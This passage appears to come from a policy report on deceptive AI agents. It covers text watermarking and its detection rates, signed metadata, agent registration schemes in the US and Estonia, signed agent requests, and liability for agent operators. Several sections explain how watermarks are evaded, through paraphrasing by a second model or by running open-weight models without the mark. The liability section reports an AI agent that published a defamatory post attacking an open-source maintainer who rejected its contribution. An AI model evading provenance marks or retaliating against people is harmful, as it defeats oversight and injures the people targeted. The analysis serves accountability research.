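A deceptive agent can leave out a disclosure because it writes the disclosure itself. Marking rules instead require the company behind an AI system to build a machine-readable sign of AI origin into the system's output. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act has required this of new systems since 2 August 2026 and of older ones since 2 December. These marks can identify a lot of AI output that nobody has tried to disguise, but they are unlikely to catch people who try to hide it.

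### Signed metadata and watermarks

Metadata is information that a file carries alongside its content, such as the date of a photograph. An image generator can label a picture as AI-made in its metadata and add a cryptographic signature. If anyone then changes the label or the picture, the signature no longer matches. The best-known format for this is C2PA, named after the industry coalition that developed it.

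The signature makes the statement hard to forge but doesn't stop anyone from deleting it. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) point out in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* that social media platforms often strip metadata automatically to save bandwidth and protect privacy.

A watermark is part of the content, so it remains when the metadata disappears. In an image, it can be a pattern of pixel changes too slight to see but detectable by software. Plain text has no pixels and can't carry metadata, so a text watermark has to be in the choice of words.

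### A watermark made of word choices

Suppose the bicycle shop's agent tells a customer that an order is on its way. At four points in the message, its model can choose between two equally good words. A secret key determines which word in each pair is favoured, and the model is more likely to choose it. An employee who writes a similar message knows nothing about the key.

| Choice | Favoured word | Agent's message | Employee's message |
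|---|---|---|---|
| order / purchase | purchase | purchase | order |
| send / ship | send | send | send |
| bike / bicycle | bicycle | bicycle | bike |
| soon / shortly | soon | shortly | soon |

A detector with the same key finds three favoured words in the agent's message ("purchase", "send" and "bicycle") and two in the employee's ("send" and "soon"). That proves nothing, because 31% of unmarked messages would contain at least three by luck. In a longer text, luck matters less. The detector can calculate a score that compares the number of favoured words with the number it would expect by chance:

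score = (favoured words − half the choices) ÷ (½ × √choices)

If the watermark raises the share of favoured words from 50% to 60%, the score grows with the number of choices.

| Choices | Favoured words | Score | Chance that unmarked text scores as high |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 12 | 0.9 | 25% |
| 100 | 60 | 2.0 | 3% |
| 200 | 120 | 2.8 | 0.3% |
| 400 | 240 | 4.0 | 0.004% |

Whoever runs the detector must pick a threshold. A threshold of 2.8 would wrongly flag about three in every 1,000 unmarked texts of 200 choices. A higher threshold reduces these false positives, but the detector then misses more marked text.

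Detecting a watermark depends on the number of real choices the model had, which can be much smaller than the number of words. A model that completes "The capital of France is" has only one good option, so the watermarking key can't influence the word it picks. Computer code and short factual answers are similarly predictable.

Commercial watermarks are subtler than this example. Google has used one called SynthID-Text in its Gemini products since 2024. According to *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026), SynthID-Text draws several candidates for the next token (a word or part of a word) from the model's usual probabilities, then uses the key to choose among them. In its standard setting, any single response is as likely as it would be without the watermark.

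### How much a real detector finds

Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two small open-weight models. They set the detector to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked text. It then detected 39% of marked prose passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words) and 56% to 59% of marked 400-token passages.

On code, the detector did little better than chance. Given one watermarked and one unmarked program, it would score the watermarked one higher only 55% to 57% of the time. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark. The researchers used a simple detector that averages the evidence from each token, and companies may get better results from their own models and detectors.

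Even a 1% false-positive rate can make a large share of accusations false when most texts are unmarked. Suppose a review site checks 10,000 reviews of 200 tokens each, of which 1,000 carry the watermark. At the measured rates, the site catches 390 of these and wrongly flags 90 others, so 19% of its accusations are false. If only 100 reviews carry the watermark, it catches 39 and wrongly flags 99, so 72% of its accusations are false.

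A correct result can also mislead. Anthropic, which began watermarking text from new Claude models in August 2026, acknowledges its mark shows that the model was involved, not that it was the author. A customer who wrote an honest review in imperfect English and had Claude polish it could therefore look like a fraudster. OpenAI gave similar reasons in 2024 for not releasing a text watermark it had built. It worried about how many false accusations the watermark would cause at scale and about non-native speakers, who rely more on AI to help them write.

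### Getting around the marks

The fraud group has little reason to fear watermarks. Many of its messages may be too short to carry a usable signal, and it can rewrite longer ones. According to Nemecek and colleagues, text watermarks mostly survive light editing but weaken substantially when a second model rewords the text. Anthropic says a complete rewrite removes its watermark. If rewriting cost a tenth of a cent per message, the group would pay $1,000 for its million messages, less than 2% of its annual profit.

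It can also avoid the mark by running an open-weight model on its own machine and leaving out the software that adds the watermark. A detector would then flag the group's messages only as often as it flags human writing. The review site in the example would accuse honest AI users and some people who wrote without AI, while missing almost all of the fraudsters.

### Why better watermarks won't fix this

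A strong watermark would be one that an attacker with limited computing power could not remove without seriously damaging the output. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, proved that no such watermark can exist if two assumptions hold:

- The attacker can judge whether an altered output answers the original request as well as the marked one did.
- The attacker can make small random changes that have a fair chance of preserving quality, and a series of such changes can reach a wide range of other good answers.

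An attacker can evade a watermark because a detector with few false positives has to leave most good answers unflagged. Someone who wants an essay can use any unmarked one that would earn the same grade, whether or not it keeps the meaning of the marked one. The attacker doesn't need to know the secret key or which type of watermark the company uses.

Both assumptions seem reasonable for ordinary prose. They fail when a request has only one good answer, but such an answer can't carry a watermark. Zhang and colleagues expected the assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improved, and models have improved greatly since 2023. In their tests, they lowered the average scores of three text watermarks below the usual detection threshold, and another AI model only slightly preferred the original texts.

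We can learn little from the proof about how much effort it takes to remove a watermark. A watermark that a skilled attacker can remove might still stop somebody who has ten minutes and no technical knowledge. Zhang and colleagues accept that weaker watermarks, which survive copying and specified kinds of editing, can make cheating and misinformation take more effort. That may be enough to deter the restaurant owner with the fake reviews, but it won't deter a group that can spread the effort of evasion over a million messages.

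### What honest companies have agreed to do

Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 50 widely used image generators for their 2025 study and found adequate machine-readable marking in 38% and visible labels on deepfakes in 8%. The law did not yet require these measures, so the figures measure voluntary adoption.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign it promise to put digitally signed metadata and a watermark in images, audio and video. Ordinary text needs only a watermark, and very short text is exempt. The companies must offer a free detector, but they may restrict text detectors to verified experts, such as police, journalists and researchers, because the results are less reliable. A wholesaler who wonders whether an email came from an AI may therefore have no way to check.

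The EU can ask little of open-weight developers. Its code requires most signatories to prohibit users from tampering with metadata marks, but developers that release a model under an open-source licence only have to advise against it in the documentation.

The European Commission (2026) reports that 266 organisations had signed the code by 18 November 2026, and 103 of them had signed the part on marking. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Midjourney are not on the list, but companies can comply in other ways. Adobe hasn't signed either, though it puts digitally signed metadata in its images.

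Systems on the market before August had until 2 December to comply. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reported that this grace period had expired. Providers of these systems now risk the same maximum fines as companies that break the disclosure duty. Three days after the deadline, it is too early to judge how many of the older systems comply.

### Platforms that overlook intact marks

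A mark in a file helps ordinary viewers only if somebody reads it. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) made 17 images and videos with ten AI tools and posted them on four platforms on 21 September. They didn't remove any marks, and 15 of the files carried signals that freely available tools could detect.

| Platform | Uploads | Labelled as AI within 24 hours |
|---|---:|---:|
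| Instagram | 17 | 14 (82%) |
| TikTok | 17 | 10 (59%) |
| X | 17 | 7 (41%) |
| YouTube | 8 | 5 (63%) |
| Total | 59 | 36 (61%) |

This is better than the result of an earlier test by the publication Indicator, in which Instagram labelled only 14% of uploads. But a deceiver who did nothing to hide their AI use would still have escaped a label 39% of the time. The platforms also removed most of the metadata, so an honest user who downloaded a file and reposted it elsewhere would usually share a copy without it. The watermarks that Google's and OpenAI's tools detect survived.

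Rijsbosch and colleagues also examined 500 public posts by hand. Among the posts they found with search terms such as "flood", "war" and "trump", they identified 43 deepfakes, and 14 of these (33%) had a platform label. Across all their searches, the deepfakes with known view counts had a median of 160,000 views. The sample is small, and the team may have missed the most convincing fakes.

The audit can't show why the other 29 had no label. Their creators may have removed the marks or used tools that add none, or the platforms may have ignored marks that were there. Platforms ignoring marks is the easiest problem to fix, and doing so would help with careless users without burdening honest creators. Until then, patchy labelling may make unlabelled fakes seem more genuine, as with the unmarked headlines in the research on false news.

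### Promises that nobody can check

Anthropic's watermark is on by default, and users can't turn it off. Some cancelled their subscriptions in protest. Within a week, more than 10,000 people had bookmarked a tool on GitHub advertised as removing the watermark, though nobody had published evidence that it worked. Many of them were presumably not fraudsters, which suggests that resenting a watermark can make even customers who mean no harm want to evade it.

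One complaint was that the watermark made Claude's output worse. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reported that experts rejected this complaint, and the tests by Nemecek and colleagues mostly support them. On prose, the watermark changed the results no more than running the model again with a different random starting point. On code, the success rate fell by about three percentage points for one model and did not fall for the other.

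But those tests used the public version of the method on other models. Nobody outside Anthropic can compare Claude's text with and without the watermark, see how strongly the company applies it, or tell whether it turns the watermark off for predictable text. Google's watermark has the same problem. Google found no difference in users' ratings of marked and unmarked responses in its own trial of nearly 20 million responses, but it published only the overall results.

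Privacy is even harder to verify. Anthropic says its watermark contains nothing that identifies a customer. The published method supports this, but a company could secretly give each customer a different key and identify the source of a text by seeing which key matched. An outsider could not distinguish that system from one with a single shared key. Nemecek and colleagues therefore want independent auditors to inspect how companies manage their keys, and companies to release matched samples and detectors that report a score. These measures would let honest users check what they have agreed to, but would not make the fraud group use a marked model.

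### China's labelling rules

Rijsbosch and colleagues list China, the EU and California among the places that legally require marking or disclosure. China requires more than the EU does. Under measures in force since September 2025, Chinese services must put a hidden label in a file's metadata and, for many kinds of content, add a visible one. Platforms must check for the hidden label and tell viewers when they find it or have other reasons to suspect AI. The measures also prohibit maliciously removing or forging labels.

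A customer can ask for content without the visible label, but the service must then keep a record of the recipient for at least six months. Investigators can use that record to trace an ordinary customer, but they will have no such record if the fraud group ran the model itself. Regulators can't learn how often such groups succeed by counting punished accounts or deleted posts, because those counts include only the unlabelled material that regulators find.

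### Marking what an agent does

Under the European Commission's guidelines, the marking duty doesn't cover web requests, browser clicks, messages that only other machines read, or source code. The provider of the bicycle shop's agent may therefore have to mark an email the agent sends to a wholesaler's staff, but doesn't have to mark an order for 40 tyres that the agent places through the wholesaler's website.

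In principle, a developer could watermark actions as well as words. Suppose a purchase involves eight two-way choices that don't affect the result, such as which of two product pages to open first, and a marked agent always takes the option that a secret key favours. A human would match all eight by luck in about one of every 2⁸ = 256 purchases, so a shop with 100,000 human purchases would mistake about 390 customers for agents. To reduce these errors, the developer would have to let the key influence choices that matter, such as which supplier to use, and the agent would serve its operator less well.

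A signed statement attached to each request would be more practical. It could name the agent, its provider or its operator, and a website could check it immediately. Like signed metadata, it would be hard to forge but easy to leave out, so it would constrain the fraud group only where websites refused requests without one. That would make it an entry requirement rather than a watermark.

### Uses that survive evasion

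Watermarks are most useful against people who don't think about them. Suppose the restaurant owner pastes ten fake reviews from a chatbot into one account without editing them. If each review contains 40 word choices and 60% of the chosen words are favoured ones, each scores only 1.3, too low to justify an accusation. Together, the reviews contain 400 choices and score 4.0. A review site with access to the detector could then look more closely at the account.

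The mark would identify the model but not the owner. Under the European Commission's guidelines, marking should not involve processing information about the creator. To find the owner, investigators would have to combine the result with the review site's account records, or ask the model provider whether it had kept any records. Leaving the owner's identity out of the mark is a reasonable protection for honest users, but it makes little difference to a careless user who posted under a real name.

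Signed metadata is better suited to proving that material is genuine than to exposing AI use, because people with genuine material want to keep the mark, while people hiding AI use want to delete it. Suppose an insurer quickly pays claims whose photographs carry a signature showing which camera took them and when, and inspects the rest. A shopkeeper who photographs a crushed delivery has a reason to keep the signature. A fraudster with an AI picture of a crushed bicycle has to forge a signature, steal a signing key or face an inspection.

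The signature doesn't prove that the scene was genuine. A fraudster could crush an old bicycle or photograph a picture on a screen. Honest customers would have to wait longer for their money if their cameras couldn't sign photographs or if they sent their photographs through a service that strips metadata.

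## When would registering agents exclude bad ones?

A register can exclude the fraud group only if three conditions hold. The sites and banks that the group needs must refuse or limit unregistered agents, credentials must be hard to steal or rent, and an operator's bad record must follow it when it registers again. Neither Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act nor Estonia's planned agent codes would ensure all three.

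### The AI AGENT Act

Warner released a discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) in June 2026 and introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July. The U.S. Senate referred it to its commerce committee. The details below come from the draft, and Davis Wright Tremaine's account of the introduced bill agrees with it on the main points.

The draft's stated purpose is to promote competition. Online platforms with more than 50 million US customers would have to give their users' chosen agents access through a dedicated interface, on the same terms as the users themselves. In return, agent providers, including people who run an agent only for themselves, would first have to register with the FTC.

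The FTC could let providers register through self-attestation, which amounts to self-declaration. The FTC, or an outside certifier it recognises, would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. The draft doesn't say whether the agent must wait for the result. If it doesn't have to, the fraud group could register under a false description and, at its usual rate of $60,000 a year, make almost $30,000 before the evaluation was due. In *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), Warner's office describes the result as a registry for "trusted AI agents", but "trusted" seems too generous if agents can join on their provider's word.

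Under the draft, platforms "may" refuse agents whose providers haven't registered and agents that repeatedly facilitate fraud, but they don't have to. The draft also doesn't specify whether the owners of a company that the FTC had deregistered could register another one. It leaves much of the problem of fraud by agents to a working group of federal agencies.

Honest providers get more detailed protection. A platform that turns an agent away on security or privacy grounds would have to explain why, report the refusal to the FTC and give the provider 14 days to fix the problem. The provider could also appeal. These rules would help the company behind the bicycle shop's agent, but the fraud group would also learn from the explanation which test it had failed.

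Even a diligent evaluator might approve a bad agent. Registered agents would owe their users duties of loyalty and care, but verifying that an agent has kept to such duties is a very hard technical problem, according to Goodman (2026) in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*. An agent's own explanation of why it acted is not reliable enough to verify this.

### Estonia's agent codes

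Estonia's scheme started from a different problem, which is that people who want an agent to do their paperwork often have to give it access to everything they can access themselves. In June 2026, the prime minister, Kristen Michal, announced official digital identities for agents. According to ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (2026), a person or company could let an agent only view data, for instance, or make payments only up to a set limit.

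The plan builds on the personal code that every Estonian resident has. Ilves (2026) explains in *Built for Delegation* that banks, pharmacies and state registers all use the same code to keep track of a person. An accountant can file a company's taxes under her own code, with rights the company has granted her. Software has no such code, so when an agent files the taxes, the tax office sees only the person whose login the agent used. Under the design Ilves described in August, each person could get a second, visibly different code for their software, with limited permissions, and many agents could share it.

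By October the Estonian government had narrowed the plan. The first version let people and companies register several agents each, but Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reports that only individuals will be able to register at first, with one agent each.

Cybernetica, an IT company that helped to design Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of criticism. It called the draft law incomplete and contradictory, and warned that adopting it as written could be dangerous. Arne Ansper, its development manager, said that registering an agent doesn't make it secure. The agent would also need to prove its identity and sign documents about as securely as a person can with an Estonian ID card. If people gave broad powers to agents with weaker protection, overall security could fall.

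This criticism concerns the second condition. An Estonian personal code isn't secret, but knowing someone's code is useless without their card or phone and the matching PIN. If an agent's code weren't protected by an equally strong key, the fraud group might be able to quote the shopkeeper's code and pass as the shopkeeper's agent. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Reason Reserve / Aruait* describes a state project to work out how public services could verify an agent's authority, which may close the gap.

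Estonia's cabinet approved a bill on 12 November, although no ministry had approved the draft by the October deadline (Teige, 2026, *Estonia's Code for AI*). Liina Vahtras, the economy minister, has said that the codes will help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name. That is useful to honest people, but it doesn't exclude fraudsters, who can choose not to register.

### A duty to check

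| Proposal | Who registers | Who verifies | What happens to the unregistered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI AGENT Act (June draft) | Companies that provide agents, and people who run their own | The FTC or a certifier, within 180 days | Large platforms may refuse them at the agent interface |
| Estonia's agent code | Individuals, with one agent each at first | The state, which ties each code to a person | They can go on using their owners' logins |
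| *How to Count AIs* | Agents that take economically significant actions | The businesses that deal with them | They might lose access to legitimate finance |

*How to Count AIs* is the only one of the three that combines a duty to register with a duty on businesses to verify registration. A bank that ignored the register would itself be breaking the law, and banks are much easier to find and fine than fraud groups. The drawback is that every business the rule covers would have to build and run a check, even if it has never had a problem with fraud.

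*Infrastructure for AI Agents* describes an agent ID that such a check might use. The ID would hold information about one running copy of an agent, including whom it acts for and what others have certified about it. Each running copy would have its own ID because two people can use the same product in very different ways. The paper notes that IDs are useful only if other parties recognise them. It compares certification to the warnings that web browsers show for sites without HTTPS, the standard for encrypted connections. Those warnings pushed honest websites to adopt encryption, but phishing sites adopted it too, which suggests that a widely available certificate proves little about its holder.

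Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote that paper, has argued separately that governing AI will require legal infrastructure, including registration and identification regimes for autonomous agents. Kevin Werbach, a legal scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, has proposed tiers of registration that bring legal benefits. If registering made an agent's contracts easier to enforce, the shop would have a reason to register. The fraud group would not, because it doesn't plan to enforce contracts in court. But if nearly every honest agent registered to get this benefit, sites could turn away unregistered agents, including the group's, without excluding many honest ones.

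All these schemes need a rule for who has to register, and that rule may miss dangerous agents. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (George Washington Law Review, 2024), Guha, Lawrence, Gailmard and colleagues object to registering AI systems generally on the grounds that the criteria a legislature can write down may not track risk. The AI AGENT Act, for example, bases registration on the size of the platform. An agent that compares tyre prices on a very large marketplace would have to register, but one that texts pensioners while pretending to be their bank would not. Platform size is a defensible criterion in a competition law, but it makes the register a poor list of dangerous agents.

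### What a credential is worth to a fraudster

Now suppose every site the fraud group uses refuses unregistered agents. The group's 1,000 agents make $60,000 a year, or $60 each, so the group will buy a credential for an agent if the agent can earn back the price before somebody cancels the credential.

| Cheapest working credential, genuine or stolen | The group loses money if cancellation comes within |
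|---:|---:|
| $2 | 12 days |
| $10 | 61 days |
| $50 | 304 days |

An evaluation after 180 days would come soon enough to make a $50 credential not worth buying, but far too late to do the same for a $10 one. Sites also have to learn when a credential has been revoked. The draft AI AGENT Act would have NIST find or write standards for communicating revocations in real time, which may be one of its more useful provisions.

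If some sites don't check credentials, the group will pay less for one. An agent that could earn $55 a year on unguarded sites gains only $5 a year from a credential, so even a $10 price would drive it away. That would look like a success to the sites with checks, but the group's victims would still lose almost as much in total.

The third condition, that a bad record follows the operator, depends on how many agents can be registered under one identity. Suppose the group pays a stranger $500 to front a company. If the company can register all 1,000 agents, the group pays 50 cents per agent, and the authorities would have to cancel the registration within three days to make the scheme unprofitable. If each person could register only one agent, the group would have to pay 1,000 strangers a total of $500,000.

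Estonia's limit of one agent per person would therefore hinder a fraud group, though the government seems to have chosen it as a cautious first step. If many agents can use the same code, enforcing the limit requires somebody to notice when that code appears in 1,000 conversations at once. The limit would also soon be too low for honest companies. An airline may need thousands of agents, so a register would have to raise the limit for operators with a good record or a verified business. The fraud group would then try to hijack or buy one of those operators.

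### An open site, an allowlist and a bank

An online forum that admits anyone would let in both the shop's agent, which presents a credential, and the fraud group's agents, which present nothing. Only the shop would have spent an afternoon registering. The forum might give credentialed agents a small privilege, such as posting without a delay, which would put the group at a slight disadvantage but wouldn't stop it.

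A wholesaler that uses allowlisting accepts orders from agents only if they show a valid credential. The shop's agent can order once it has one. The group has to buy or steal credentials, hijack an agent that has one, or pose as a person on the wholesaler's ordinary website. Posing as a person is probably the easiest, because the group's agents already do it.

Pretending to be human helps the group much less at a bank, because the bank checks the identity of human customers too. The group needs an account in a false or borrowed name whether a person or a program operates it. The bank's existing checks already make it the hardest of the three to enter, and a register of agents adds little to them. The register adds nothing when the victim makes the transfer, which is how the group usually gets paid, because the bank then sees a correctly identified customer sending money to a stranger.

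Limited permissions help the bank more with hijacked agents. Suppose the shop keeps $40,000 in its account and lets its agent log in as the owner. Someone who hijacks the agent might take all of it. If the agent instead has its own credential, limited to $500 a day, and the shop notices the theft after two days, the loss is $1,000. The shop and the bank both want this control, and it works even if no criminal ever registers anything.

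### Signed requests and card networks

Websites can already check some agents without a government register. Web Bot Auth, a method that engineers have been developing through the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, replaces the name that a bot gives itself with a cryptographic signature. It works like this:

1. The company behind an agent creates a secret key and publishes the matching public key at a fixed address on its own website.
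2. The agent uses the secret key to sign part of each request, including the name of the site it is visiting and the time at which the signature expires.
3. The site fetches the public key and confirms that the signature is genuine and still valid.
4. The site decides what to do, according to its own policy.

Someone who copies a signature can't use it on another site or after it expires, but a thief who gets the secret key can sign anything until the company replaces it.

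As with email and phone calls, a valid signature doesn't show that the signer is honest, so a site also needs a list of domains it trusts or a record of how each domain has behaved.

The signature also usually belongs to the company that provides the agent, not to the operator. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, an early adopter, signs its requests as OpenAI's. If one of its users is a fraudster, a site that sees only this signature must either accept that user or block all ChatGPT agent users. A bad record would follow the operator only if the provider acted on complaints or gave sites some way to tell its users apart.

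The card networks have gone further, because they can tie an agent to a payment. Visa launched its Trusted Agent Protocol with the internet company Cloudflare in October 2025. An agent signs its requests, much as in Web Bot Auth, and the merchant can check that Visa has approved it. The signature also shows whether the agent is browsing or paying. Mastercard's Agent Pay requires agents to register before they can make payments. It gives them a substitute for the customer's card number that Mastercard can restrict or cancel without replacing the card.

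These schemes come closest to meeting all three conditions. A merchant has a reason to check, because a fraudulent sale may cost it money. A stolen substitute number has limited uses. The networks already track bad merchants and can track bad agents in the same way. But the schemes protect card payments, and the fraud group prefers bank transfers and cryptocurrency.

Adoption was still early when the schemes began. Visa said in December 2025 that it and its partners had completed hundreds of purchases by agents, on a network that handles hundreds of millions of payments a day. The number has probably grown a lot since. Websites generally could verify only seven of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, so a site that refused agents it couldn't verify would have turned away most of them.

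### Agents that pose as people

A strict check on agents gives an adversary a reason to pass its agents off as people. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests separate channels for agent traffic, and the AI AGENT Act would create something similar on large platforms. But the act leaves out agents that control a user's browser, so the fraud group could keep using the channel meant for people, and the site would have to start checking people too.

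Requiring all visitors to prove their identity can do more harm than good. Suppose a wholesaler's ordinary website gets 10,000 visits a day, 9,900 from humans and 100 from the group's agents. If the identity check wrongly turns away 2% of humans, the wholesaler loses 198 genuine visits to stop at most 100 fraudulent ones. The remaining human visitors also have to identify themselves just to browse.

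Proof of personhood is meant to make that check less intrusive. *Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a trusted issuer, such as a government, give each person no more than one credential. The person's phone can then prove to a website that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one. The website sees a pseudonym that stays the same on every visit, so it can limit each person to one account and keep a banned person out. Other websites see different pseudonyms, so sites can't use them to tell that they share a visitor.

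The fraud group would need 1,000 people's credentials to run 1,000 separate accounts on one site. It could afford to rent them if each cost less than $60 a year, or $5 a month. Many people might accept that, judging by how cheaply vendors sell phone verifications. People who rent out their credentials risk being banned from the site, which should raise the price, but only if they care about using it.

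A personhood credential can show that a real person is behind an account, but not that a human is using it, because the owner can hand the credential to an agent, honestly or not. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* mentions linking an agent to a real person in this way as one way to make it accountable without publishing anyone's name.

The privacy protection also makes bans less effective. If websites can't link a person's pseudonyms, a ban on one site doesn't carry over to the next. A fraudster who works on 20 sites has to be caught 20 times, so the system's own design prevents it from meeting the third condition. Linking the pseudonyms would fix this, but it would also let websites assemble a record of everything a person does online. A compromise is to have a trusted intermediary hold the real identity and disclose it only for legal action. The intermediary then becomes an attractive target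 for hackers, as South Korea's websites did when they had to collect real names.

### Small operators and gatekeepers

Entry rules tend to favor operators with a compliance department. If a small shop rents its agent, the provider handles registration and spreads the cost over all its customers. If the shop builds its own agent from an open-weight model, the draft AI AGENT Act would make it register as a provider, presumably with the same duties as a large technology company. Many small operators would rent instead, which would leave them with less choice and bring more customers to a few large providers.

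Estonia's narrowed plan would exclude the shop, since companies can't register at first. Most foreigners also wouldn't have an Estonian personal code to link an agent to. A website that demanded an agent code would therefore turn away nearly all of the world's honest agents, which is a good reason not to demand one yet.

Whoever controls the list also gains power over competitors. Amazon's disputes over shopping agents show that a retailer can have commercial as well as security reasons to keep agents out. The draft act tries to limit this by allowing appeals and requiring any fee to be proportionate to the cost and risk of giving access. If agent providers can choose their certifier, lenient certifiers may get the most business. The draft bars any certifier that gets most of its revenue from a single agent provider or platform, but one that gets all of its revenue from 20 agent providers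 would qualify.

A public register gives the power to the government instead. Goodman points out that the Supreme Court's 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* upheld the president's authority to fire the heads of independent agencies, and worries that the registration requirement assumes a more independent FTC than now exists. An agency under political pressure could be slow to approve a disfavoured company's agents or quick to remove them. Either would do more damage to an honest company as more sites refused unregistered agents.

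## Whom can liability reach?

A victim can use a register to find out whose agent caused the harm. Liability makes the operator pay for it, and operators who expect to pay have a reason to be careful. This works fairly well on a business like the bicycle shop. It has much less effect on an operator who is anonymous or has no money, so victims and lawmakers often look for someone else to hold responsible.

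### Negligence and strict liability

Suppose the shop's agent can read customers' details, and a mistake could expose them and do $100,000 of harm. The shop has three options.

| Precaution | Cost per year | Chance of the mistake | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | $0 | 3% | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Limit what the agent can read | $600 | 1% | $1,000 | $1,600 |
| Have an employee approve every action | $2,500 | 0.5% | $500 | $3,000 |

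The access limits have the lowest total cost, so a good rule would lead the shop to choose them. Under strict liability, an operator pays for the harm its agent causes, however careful the operator was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than a court considers reasonable. If the shop can pay in full and courts consider the access limits reasonable, it will choose them under either rule. Strict liability costs it $1,600 a year on average, while negligence costs it $600 because its customers bear the other $1,000.

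The choice between strict liability and negligence affects whether the shop uses the agent. Suppose the agent saves the shop $1,200 a year but costs more than that once customers' losses are included. The shop will give up the agent under strict liability but keep it under negligence. Strict liability also spares victims from proving what the operator should have done. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes strict liability for those who deploy agents as an unsettled legal question, and warns that operators may avoid agents if they have no practical way to manage or insure the risk.

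### Too poor to pay or too hard to find

Both rules assume that the operator can pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses what happens when it can't. Someone with $30,000 in assets can lose only that much, so they will treat liability for $100,000 of harm as if it were $30,000.

Consider an operator with the same agent as the shop but only $25,000.

| Precaution | Expected cost under strict liability | Expected cost under negligence |
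|---|---:|---:|
| None | 3% × $25,000 = $750 | $750 |
| Access limits | $600 + 1% × $25,000 = $850 | $600 |

Under strict liability, this operator saves $100 by doing nothing. Under negligence, the access limits are the cheaper choice because they remove the liability instead of just making it less likely. Shavell proved that negligence has this advantage over a range of asset levels, which in this example is $20,000 to $30,000. Neither rule makes an operator careful below that range, but both do above it, so the shop, with $40,000 in its account, would still choose the access limits.

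The comparison leaves out that money spent on precautions is no longer available to pay victims. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that strict liability can produce more care than negligence once the model includes this, so negligence does not always have the advantage.

Poor operators also take on too much risk. Suppose the agent saves the operator with $25,000 the same $1,200 a year. Under strict liability, that operator will run the agent without precautions, because the $1,200 it saves is more than the $750 it expects to pay in damages, even though the expected harm is $3,000.

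Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, add the "disappearing defendant", whom nobody brings to court. Suppose victims could trace the shop's agent to the shop only half the time. Under strict liability, doing nothing would then cost the shop $600 on average, while the access limits would cost $800. Even a shop that could pay full damages would have a financial reason to skip the limits, as a shop too poor to pay them would.

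The fraud group benefits from both problems. If a court has a 1% chance of finding the group and can seize only $5,000 from it, the group's expected damages are $50 a year, against a profit of $60,000. Prison would be a bigger threat, and Shavell lists criminal penalties among the remedies for people without assets, but the police would also have to find the group.

### An agent with an unknown operator

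Scott Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an AI agent with the GitHub account MJ Rathbun proposed a change to Matplotlib's code. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own machines. Shambaugh closed the proposal because Matplotlib requires a human to take part in new contributions and he had set the task aside for beginners. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written that accused him of prejudice (Willison, 2026).

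When Shambaugh wrote *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, nobody had claimed the agent, and he could not trace it. He reported that GitHub records showed it had worked day and night for 59 hours and had published the attack eight hours into that stretch. About a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its post.

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The operator called the project a "social experiment" in whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. In the statement that Shambaugh published, the operator denied having ordered the post or read it beforehand. When the agent reported comments from other people, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The agent's personality file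 included the line "Don't stand down" and described the agent as a programming god, but contained no instruction to attack anyone. The agent kept running for six days after the post.

Nobody can verify this version of events. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it. He found clues to the operator's location but chose not to publish them. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the account then became inactive.

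The operator ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data, but neglected harm to others. Shavell's model predicts this behavior from someone who doesn't expect to pay damages. One case can't show that the threat of a lawsuit would have changed the operator's behavior, but reading the blog post before it went out would have taken a few minutes.

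### "The agent did it"

Since January 2026, defendants in California who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, which had been the operator's main excuse. They can still argue that they took reasonable care, or that something else caused the harm.

A Canadian tribunal had already reached a similar result in 2024. Air Canada's chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about a discount, and the tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. *Law at the Speed of AI* goes further and argues that unpredictability is no excuse under ordinary negligence law either. An operator has to foresee the kind of harm, not the exact way it happens, and after several well-known incidents, any operator should know that agents sometimes exceed their instructions.

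These rules determine who is responsible once the defendant is in court. They would have helped Shambaugh only if he had known whom to sue. *How to Count AIs* uses the term "thin identity" for the missing link between each of an agent's actions and some human behind it.

### Suing the companies that make agents

Developers are usually easier to find than operators. The EU's new product liability directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it was not negligent, and a court must consider the product's ability to keep learning after it is sold. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can often sue its importer or representative instead.

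The directive would not have helped Shambaugh, however, because it covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not damage to a reputation. It also does not cover purely financial losses, such as those of the fraud group's victims, and it exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

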